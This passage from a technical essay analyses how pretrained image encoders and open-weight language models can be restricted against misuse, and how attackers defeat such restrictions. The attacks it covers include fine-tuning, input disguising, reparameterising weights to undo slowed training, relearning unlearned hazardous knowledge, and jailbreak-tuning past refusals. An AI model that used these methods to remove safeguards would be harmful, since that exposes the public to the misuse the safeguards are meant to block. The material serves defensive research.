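Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in V can reach, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without the input. Their difference is the usable information. If V contains every classifier, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, the XOR features from the previous section have no usable information, although they determine the label.

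Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted, encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt the message can use only the plain text. Similarly, an encoder that turns pixels into features can make more of the information in an image usable by a small classifier.

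A domain restriction can therefore succeed without erasing any information. The original encoder raises the usable information about the label from I_V(X → Y) to I_V(f(X) → Y), and the owner wants to reverse that increase for prohibited pictures. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that features can have high mutual information with a label but low usable information if they encode it in a highly nonlinear form.

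Xu and colleagues also prove that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information if V is simple enough. For many common families, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. But the owner still has to choose V, and the attacker can use a classifier outside it. The definition also uses the best classifier in V, which an attacker with 60 labelled pictures usually can't find.

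### Counting the labels

Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort a probe needs in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice has feature vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She first sends a small block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the labels are easy to learn from the features, the probe soon predicts well and the later blocks need few bits. The total number of bits therefore depends on how quickly the probe learns as well as how well it predicts in the end.

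The result can contradict accuracy. Voita and Titov trained probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, a language model, to predict either a word's real part of speech or a tag assigned to that word at random. Accuracy was higher on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but sending them took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. The extra kilobits reflect the greater effort needed to memorise the random tags.

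Whitney and colleagues ask more directly how many labels an attacker would need. For a target loss ε, they define

$$n_\varepsilon(f) = \min\{\, n : L(f,n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where L(f, n) is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on n labelled examples with features from f. They compared three kinds of features for classifying MNIST digits. One came from a small network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, one was the raw pixels, and one came from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, trained on MNIST itself.

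| Features | Loss with 60 labels | Loss with 31,936 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder trained on MNIST | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 |

The autoencoder's features were the best with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936, so how encoders rank can depend on how many labels the test uses. EncoderLock's attackers had at least 6,000 labelled images when MNIST was the prohibited domain. An encoder that doesn't help an attacker who has 6,000 labels could still help considerably one who has only 60 and needs the help most.

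### A goal the owner could meet

A realistic goal is that the restricted encoder should add nothing to what the attacker could already do. Let E be the set of other encoders available to the attacker, who can also ignore them all and train from scratch. Let a(E; n, c) be the highest expected accuracy that any attack can reach with these encoders, n labelled pictures and an amount c of computation. The restricted encoder f′ meets the standard if

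$$a(E \cup \{f'\};\, n, c) \ \le\ a(E;\, n, c) + \tau$$

for every n and c that the owner considers realistic, where τ is a small tolerance.

The left side allows the attacker to combine f′ with other encoders, which can help even if f′ is useless by itself. Suppose f′ returns one of the two features whose XOR is the label, and a public encoder returns the other. Neither feature predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. So making the output of f′ independent of the label protects only against classifiers that use no other features. A test for this standard should also train probes on the concatenated feature vectors of f′ and a good public encoder.

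The attacker's best alternative will often be a public encoder. In Whitney and colleagues' experiment, even a small network trained on photographs cut the number of labelled digits needed from 31,936 to 3,395. This was a single experiment on an easy task, and the numbers are rough because the researchers tested only selected amounts of data. But the tank customer, who has only a few hundred photographs, would have even more reason to use a public encoder.

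This standard is easier to meet than the train-from-scratch test, which some of Ding and colleagues' digit encoders passed. The threshold is the performance of the attacker's best alternative, so it can't be lower than the performance of training from scratch. A restricted encoder that does no better than training from scratch also does no better than the best public encoder, at least if the attacker uses the restricted encoder alone.

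A restriction can also meet this standard without achieving anything. Any attacker can download the unrestricted version of the vision transformer that Ding and colleagues restricted, so the restricted copy meets the standard, but the original would too. A restriction helps only where the owner's encoder is better on the prohibited domain than anything else the attacker can obtain, which might be the case for a company with a private collection of satellite or medical images.

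One objection is that the standard excuses every owner. If ten companies release equally capable encoders, each can say that its own release makes no difference because the other nine are available. I think the objection is right about what the ten companies should do together, but it doesn't make the standard wrong for one company acting alone. A regulator could apply the standard to all ten at once by leaving their encoders out of E.

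A harder problem is that the owner can't calculate either side of the inequality. Each is a maximum over all attacks, but experiments give only the best attack found so far. An owner who puts more effort into training a classifier without f′ than into training one with it will find that the encoder passes.

### The least-privilege theorem

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility result for a related problem in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. In their setting, a user sends features of a private record to a service provider. The features should let the provider predict one label, such as whether the person in a photograph is smiling, and reveal nothing else about the record. The term "least privilege" comes from the computer security rule that a program should have only the privileges it needs for its job.

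The provider learns the label in any case, so Stadler and colleagues count only what the features add to it. Take any attribute S of the record, and compare the accuracy of the best guess from the features and the label with that of the best guess from the label alone. An encoder satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if this ratio is at most 2^γ for every possible attribute:

$$\frac{\Pr[S = \hat S(Z,Y)]}{\Pr[S = \hat S(Y)]} \le 2^{\gamma}$$

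The theorem assumes that there are finitely many possible records and labels, and that every label has some chance of being correct for every record. The second assumption suits subjective labels, such as whether a face is smiling, because people may disagree about them. Under these assumptions, an encoder can't satisfy the principle with parameter γ and also improve the prediction of the intended label by a factor of more than 2^γ. For example, if the features make the intended prediction 1.8 times as accurate as guessing the most common label, some attribute leaks by a factor of at least about 1.8.

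The proof has three steps. For a given encoder, the largest possible leak over all attributes has a known formula:

$$\max_{y} \sum_{z} \ \max_{x \text{ possible given } y} P(z \mid x)$$

Every record is possible under every label, so the condition "given y" makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the sum over z of the largest P(z|x). This is the leak for someone who doesn't know the label. The label depends on the features only through the record, so by a version of the data-processing inequality, the features can't improve predictions of the intended label by more than this factor.

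For an encoder without randomness, the sum is the number of different vectors it can produce. Suppose two photographs, a and b, are equally common and the encoder gives them different vectors. People label photograph a "smiling" 90% of the time and photograph b 10% of the time. The vectors raise the accuracy of predicting this label from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8.

An attribute might take one of ten equally likely values when the label is "smiling", with nine occurring only with photograph a and one only with b. From the label alone, the provider guesses the value correctly 10% of the time. If the features also reveal the photograph, the provider is right one time in nine for a and every time for b, which comes to 0.9 × 1/9 + 0.1 = 20%. If "not smiling" has a matching set of values, the attribute leaks by a factor of two, meaning that the features double the provider's chance of guessing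 it.

The attribute in this example is artificial, and the theorem guarantees only that some attribute leaks, which may be one that nobody cares about. Stadler and colleagues' experiments are more worrying in practice. They used about 13,000 face photographs and twelve ordinary attributes, such as "smiling" and "pale skin". For every attribute they used as the intended task, at least one other leaked by more than the features helped with the task. When they trained the encoder to hide the attribute that leaked most, another still leaked by more than the features helped with the task.

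The assumption about labels is essential. If the record fully determines the label, the encoder can return just the label and leak nothing else. But if every label is possible for every record, only a constant or purely random output leaks nothing at all.

The theorem doesn't rule out domain restrictions, because an owner wants to block one named domain, not every attribute that anyone could define. More importantly, the features leak no information about any attribute to an attacker who already has the record. An owner who wanted to sell an encoder that helps with only one task might still face a similar limit, measured in labels saved instead of information leaked, but the theorem doesn't prove one.

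### Why the encoder has to recognise prohibited pictures

The owner could also try adding noise to the features. Under local differential privacy, an encoder's output is random, and no vector is more than 2^ε times as likely for one picture as for another:

$$P(f(x) = z) \le 2^{\varepsilon}\, P(f(x') = z) \quad \text{for all } x, x', z$$

Stadler and colleagues show that this implies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε. It also limits every classifier that sees one vector per picture to at most 2^ε times majority-class accuracy. With ten equally common classes and ε = 0.5, the ceiling is about 14%, whatever the classifier. (If the attacker can draw fresh noise by sending the same picture twice, the limit doubles to 2ε.)

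But this ceiling also applies to the source domain. To allow 90% accuracy on ten source classes, 2^ε must be at least 9, and then the ceiling for ten prohibited classes is also 90%. A guarantee that applies equally to all pictures can't block the prohibited domain while allowing the source domain. The encoder has to treat prohibited pictures differently, so it has to recognise them in some way.

The simplest design makes this explicit. Let r(x) be 1 if a recogniser judges that a picture is prohibited and 0 otherwise. The encoder returns a fixed vector c for prohibited pictures and its ordinary features for the rest:

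$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } r(x) = 1 \\ f(x) & \text{if } r(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the encoder outputs the same constant c for two pictures, no classifier can use that output to tell them apart. Adding features from other encoders doesn't change this, because c is still the same for both pictures.

Besides a constant, the owner can safely return vectors that the attacker could easily compute without the owner's encoder, since any attack that used them would work just as well with the attacker's own copies. For example, the owner could return a public encoder's features for every prohibited picture. The attacker would then learn nothing new from those vectors except which pictures the recogniser had flagged.

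But the flag may be useful to an attacker. Someone searching thousands of aerial photographs for tanks could use an encoder that returns the same unusual vector for every photograph containing one. The owner could hide the flag by returning the features of a randomly chosen permitted picture, always the same one for a given input. The attacker could still look for flagged pictures indirectly, for example by checking whether slightly different versions of a picture get unrelated vectors.

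### Pictures the recogniser misses

The design protects only the pictures that the recogniser catches. Suppose it misses 5% of military vehicles, and a probe on the ordinary features classifies 60% of those correctly. For the other 95%, the attacker guesses the most common answer and is right 20% of the time. The attacker's overall accuracy is then 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 20% = 22%. Of a thousand labelled pictures, only about 50 would have useful features for the attacker to train on.

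That is good protection if the misses are random, but the recogniser may miss far more of the attacker's pictures than of the owner's pictures, which it was trained on. EncoderLock has no separate recogniser, but it had this problem when it blocked MNIST digits but left USPS digits almost as easy to classify as before.

The owner can widen the recogniser's definition of a prohibited picture, but this will also block more permitted ones. If the recogniser flags every vehicle with tracks, it will catch more tanks and also more bulldozers. Where to set the limit depends on which errors the owner prefers, and that can't be determined by a theorem about classifiers.

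### Disguised pictures

An attacker can also change a picture until the recogniser accepts it. The disguising attack in *Jailbreaking the Non-Transferable Barrier via Test-Time Data Disguising* worked in a similar way against NTL and CUTI-domain models. It needs a small sample of permitted pictures, some unlabelled prohibited ones, and the model's output scores. It recovered more accuracy when the permitted and prohibited domains were similar collections of photographs than when they differed more.

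Hiding the scores would have been a weak defence, because most of the improvement came from a simpler version of the attack that didn't use the scores to design the disguise. But the models had no separate recogniser and the attacker relied on the owner's classifier, so it is unknown how well such disguises would work against an encoder that returns a constant. That encoder's refusals would all look the same, so the attacker would learn little from a failed disguise about how to improve it, but would know at once when one succeeded.

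A disguise also has to preserve the details that distinguish one type of tank from another, such as the turret and the tracks, and a good enough recogniser could check for them. Researchers can sometimes prove that a classifier's answer stays the same under very small changes to a picture, but a disguise can change the picture much more than these proofs cover.

The owner could train the recogniser on disguised pictures, then invent new disguises and train it again, much as EncoderLock does with fresh probes. But a recogniser that catches every disguise in a finite set may still miss one outside it. Hong and colleagues' benchmark appeared a month before the disguising attack and doesn't test anything like it. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published defence against the attack.

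## What changes when the attacker can retrain the encoder as well?

An attacker who can retrain the encoder can undo the owner's changes to it, so even a restriction that defeats every possible probe may not survive fine-tuning (further training on new data). Suppose the owner has pushed every value in an encoder's last layer below zero for tanks. The network then replaces all these values with zeros, and no probe can tell one tank from another. An attacker who has the weights can add a constant to each value before this replacement, and the differences between tanks reappear.

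Ordinary fine-tuning might miss this repair. A unit that outputs zero for a picture passes back no gradient for that picture, so if every unit outputs zero for every picture of a tank, gradient descent on those pictures leaves the encoder unchanged. A fine-tuning attack can therefore fail, as a badly trained probe can, even when another attack on the same weights would succeed.

Since the attacker can always train from scratch, the owner can only try to make fine-tuning cost as much as starting again.

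### Simulating the attacker's fine-tuning

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, set themselves this goal for image classifiers and image generators. EncoderLock trains against fresh probes, whereas SOPHON, which came earlier, trains against fine-tuned copies of the whole model. Each round has four steps:

1. The owner copies the model and picks a fine-tuning setting at random. The learning rate ranges from 0.000001 to 0.01 and the batch size from 50 to 250. The copy either keeps its last layer or gets a new random one.
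2. The owner trains all the copy's weights on prohibited images for 50 steps. After each step, the owner measures the copy's performance on other prohibited images.
3. The owner adds up these measurements and changes the original model so that its fine-tuned copies would do worse.
4. The owner trains the original model on source images to repair the damage.

Deng and colleagues run 800 rounds on three NVIDIA A100 processors, each simulating one attacker per round. That comes to 120,000 simulated training steps, 24 times as many as the attacker takes in their main test.

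Step 3 is the difficult one, because the owner has to know how a change to the starting weights would affect the attacker's result 50 steps later. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ_K the copy's weights after K steps, and J the loss that the owner wants to reduce. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent with learning rate α, the exact gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} J(\theta_K) = \Big[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} (I - \alpha H_k)\Big]\, \nabla J(\theta_K)$$

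where H_k, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the attacker's loss at step k. These curvature terms are expensive, so SOPHON leaves them out and uses ∇J(θ_K) alone. This shortcut takes account of where the attacker ended up but ignores how a different start would have changed the attacker's path.

The choice of J also matters. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy grows as the model gets worse, so training to increase cross-entropy easily diverges. Deng and colleagues instead minimise either −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label, or a loss that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all labels. The gradients of both losses shrink as training approaches its goal, and more than 200 runs showed no instability. The first loss needs labels and blocks one task, such as predicting race from photographs of faces, while leaving others possible. The second needs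 no labels and is meant to block every classification of the prohibited images.

The main experiment used a network called CAFormer, with ImageNette as the source domain and CIFAR-10 as the prohibited domain. SOPHON lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning. A network trained from scratch reached 62.7%.

| Starting model | Retrain everything | Train a new last layer only | New last layer, retrain everything |
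|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 84.8 | 44.5 | 85.1 |
| NTL | 84.4 | 56.2 | 86.7 |
| SOPHON | 15.2 | 10.4 | 13.3 |

Fine-tuning removed the NTL restriction completely. A new last layer performed better on the NTL encoder than on the unrestricted one, although in NTLBench the same kind of attack did no better than chance against NTL.

Some of SOPHON's apparently excellent scores show the same sign of failed training as EncoderLock's. With SVHN prohibited, the fine-tuned model scored 19.6% after both the first and the twentieth epochs in all five runs. This is the share of 1s in the SVHN test set (5,099 of 26,032 images). On MNIST, the score stayed at 11.3% for most of the attack, which also matches the share of 1s. The models probably gave every image the same label.

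Those attacks used gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.0001. Deng and colleagues also tried optimisers that adapt their step sizes, and extended those attacks from 20 epochs to 50 when accuracy began to rise.

| Optimiser | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs | From scratch, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 10.6 | not given | 62.2 |
| Adagrad | 22.2 | 49.8 | 64.2 |
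| Adadelta | 56.4 | 78.8 | 64.4 |
| Adam | 50.2 | 75.6 | 63.5 |

Deng and colleagues report that an attacker using Adadelta or Adam ended 10 to 13 points above training from scratch, but took about ten times as many epochs. They call such a result a partial success for the attacker.

One objection in the peer-review summary printed with the paper is that the tests cover only some ways of training, and it is unclear how the results would carry over to others. The Adam result is worse for the owner than that objection suggests, because SOPHON simulates Adam in every round and the attacker still succeeded just by training for longer. The simulated attacker stops after 50 steps, a fifth of an epoch in the main test, whereas the real attacker's accuracy stayed at 10% for ten epochs and then began to recover.

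Averages can also hide successful attacks. At a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy after 20 epochs averaged 39.2% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 34.8 points, which would be consistent with two runs near 80% and three near 10%. This is a failure for the owner, because an attacker would keep the best run. In NTLBench, where other researchers ran the attacks, retraining the whole network raised SOPHON's accuracy on the prohibited domain to about 70%.

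### A filter inside an image generator

The encoder in the previous section returns a constant for any picture it recognises as prohibited. If a separate piece of software does the recognising, an attacker with the code can delete it. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. In Stable Diffusion, a diffusion module produces a compressed picture and a decoder turns it into pixels. Li, Pang and colleagues train the decoder to return a blank image when the compressed picture is unsafe and to work normally otherwise, so there is no separate filter to remove.

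They then protect the decoder and the diffusion module against fine-tuning, using a procedure based on SOPHON. Each module goes through 1,500 rounds, and each round simulates 20 steps of an attack.

Li and colleagues tested the result by fine-tuning the diffusion module on 200 captioned unsafe images. They measured how well its output matched unsafe prompts, on a scale where a blank image scores about 15. Among earlier defences, ESD reached 32.5 after one step and SafeGen reached 34.2 within ten. Patronus stayed at about 17.5 throughout.

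Li and colleagues put the protection's limit at about 2,000 images and 500 training steps. Beyond that, the model begins to produce occasional unsafe images. They estimate that an attacker needs ten times the data and 25 times the computation needed to break earlier defences. But 500 steps is a short training run, and the owner has to simulate 30,000 steps per module to achieve this protection.

Li and colleagues also tested the decoder separately by pairing it with the original diffusion module, as if an attacker had already broken the protection on that module. This test is necessary, but anyone who could download the original diffusion module could usually download the original decoder too.

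### Slowing the attacker down

Instead of simulating attacks, an owner can try to slow them down, for example by raising the condition number as *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* does. That method relies on a standard result about gradient descent on a strongly convex loss:

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\, \|w_0 - w^*\|^2$$

Here w_t is the attacker's probe after t steps, w* is the best probe, and κ is the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. A large κ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly.

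The effect on deep networks was modest in some cases. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, with classifying car photographs as the harmful task, the method multiplied the condition number by 2.4. By the formula, the attacker might then need about 2.4 times as many steps. The model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.2% to 62.4%. On a vision transformer, the condition number rose 7.9-fold, and ImageNet accuracy went up slightly.

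These figures apply only to linear probes on frozen features. An attacker who retrains the encoder changes the features, and the condition number changes with them.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the formula also has a more basic weakness as a defence. It puts an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the best probe, so it guarantees a minimum speed for the attacker, whereas the owner wants a maximum. For example, the loss ½(10,000a² + b²) has a condition number of 10,000, but an attacker who starts at a = 1 and b = 0 can reach the minimum in one step with a learning rate of 1/10,000, because they only need to move in the steep direction.

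Nguyen and colleagues derive bounds that also depend on the size of the gradients along the attacker's path. Their method, BECON, therefore tries to place a language model on a plateau, where harmful training starts with small gradients. If g is the gradient of the harmful loss L_H, a small step of length ρ in the attacker's best direction gives

$$L_H\Big(\theta - \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big) \approx L_H(\theta) - \rho\,\|g\|$$

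BECON penalises this improvement, which amounts to simulating one step of an attacker's training, whereas SOPHON simulates 50. BECON is also meant to raise the condition number. To save compute, it estimates curvature from the largest and smallest gradients among small groups of harmful examples.

The plateau contributes more than the condition number does. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. A moderation model then flagged 23.9% of its answers to malicious prompts. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%.

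Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, show how an attacker can defeat defences of this kind. They first built such a defence, which increases the largest singular values of some weight matrices. These values control how strongly a layer can stretch its input. The method then inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs, but the loss is steeper, which forces the attacker to take tiny training steps. Applying the method to ten layers of a language model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds.

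Suppose a model computes ax₁ + bx₂, the loss has a curvature of 1 in both a and b, and the attacker needs to change b. To slow retraining, the owner replaces a with two weights, 10,000 and a/10,000, whose product is still a. The curvature for the second of these weights is now 100 million, so an attacker who uses one step size for all the weights must choose a tiny one, and correcting b takes hundreds of millions of steps. But the attacker can recover the original model by multiplying the two weights together.

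Rosati and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods for slowing convergence, including their own, is vulnerable to an attacker who knows enough about the defence. Such an attacker can restore fast learning while increasing the model's size only linearly. They conclude that protection against deliberate attackers will need methods that don't rely on slowing convergence. Slower training may still help against accidental misuse.

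### Relearning in language models

Developers try to remove hazardous knowledge from language models by unlearning, further training that makes the model do badly on a chosen subject. They often measure the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Random guessing scores 25% on its biology section.

The results of *Beyond Forgetting* suggest that, as with image encoders, a model can resist attempts to read out the knowledge and still be easy to retrain.

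Rosati and colleagues measured how quickly several altered versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct relearned the biology material. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of training steps in brackets. RMU is the unlearning method introduced with WMDP, and TAR is a tamper-resistant training method.

| Method | Before the attack | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
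|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 (510) | 62.5 (40) | 65.1 (23) |
| ELM | 20.4 | 60.7 (120) | 63.5 (33) | 67.1 (20) |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 (510) | 61.3 (66) | 63.1 (46) |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | 46.8 (510) | 62.9 (40) | 65.0 (33) |
| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 (510) | 60.9 (126) | 61.8 (66) |

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, describes it as the first method to withstand the paper's own red-teaming and concludes that progress on the problem is tractable. At the lowest learning rate in the table, TAR holds while all the other methods fail at least in part. At five times that rate, TAR fails and the model relearns the material in 126 steps. The attacker still needs about three times as many steps against TAR as against RMU, but both training runs are very short.

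Rosati and colleagues write that existing methods fail under systematic evaluation. They cite their own tests and a 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues on the durability of safeguards for open-weight models.

The length of the attack matters as much as the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful examples only, then measured how often a moderation model flagged their answers to malicious prompts.

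| Method | 5 epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON looks best after 5 epochs and RepNoise after 20, but after 100 epochs there is little difference between the three methods. BECON's score also depends on the attacker's learning rate, rising from 1.0% at a rate of 0.00001 to 34.3% at 0.00005 and 54.8% at 0.0005. A plateau slows an attacker who takes small steps, but the attacker can take larger ones. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

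Nguyen and colleagues combined BECON with NPO, one of the unlearning methods in the previous table, on a different language model. After three epochs of relearning, accuracy on the biology questions was 51% for NPO alone and 26% for the combination. With 60 relearning examples, accuracy was 63% for NPO alone and 36% for the combination. The combination clearly resisted relearning better in both tests, but the attacks were small.

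*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion about current defences in a wider comparison. It tests 21 open-weight language models against nine kinds of tampering and searches for effective attack settings separately for each model and attack. Defences added during alignment, when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, largely fail under this search. The most severe attack is usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with prompts designed to get past a model's refusals.

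### Leaving the knowledge out

The speed of relearning suggests that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, since forty training steps are probably too few to teach a model much biology from scratch. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies of models' internal workings that also suggest this.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge rather than just reactivate it. The main drawback is that an owner who already has a trained model would have to pretrain a new one.

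A fair test of filtering compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues note that the unfiltered base model from *Deep Ignorance* has an effective minimum learning rate of about 0.00001. If an attack uses a lower rate and fails on the filtered model, that doesn't show that filtering helped, because the same attack might fail on the unfiltered model too.

Filtering the pretraining data would probably do less for an image encoder than for a language model. Hazardous knowledge in text includes particular facts, which a model is unlikely to reproduce if they weren't in its training data. An image encoder helps with new classes because it has learned to represent edges, textures and shapes, and it can learn these from almost any photographs. Deng and colleagues pretrained an unrestricted network on ImageNette, which has no digit classes. After fine-tuning on SVHN's house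 numbers, it reached 93.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for a network trained from scratch. An owner could remove every image of a tank from the pretraining data and still release an encoder that makes tanks easier to classify.
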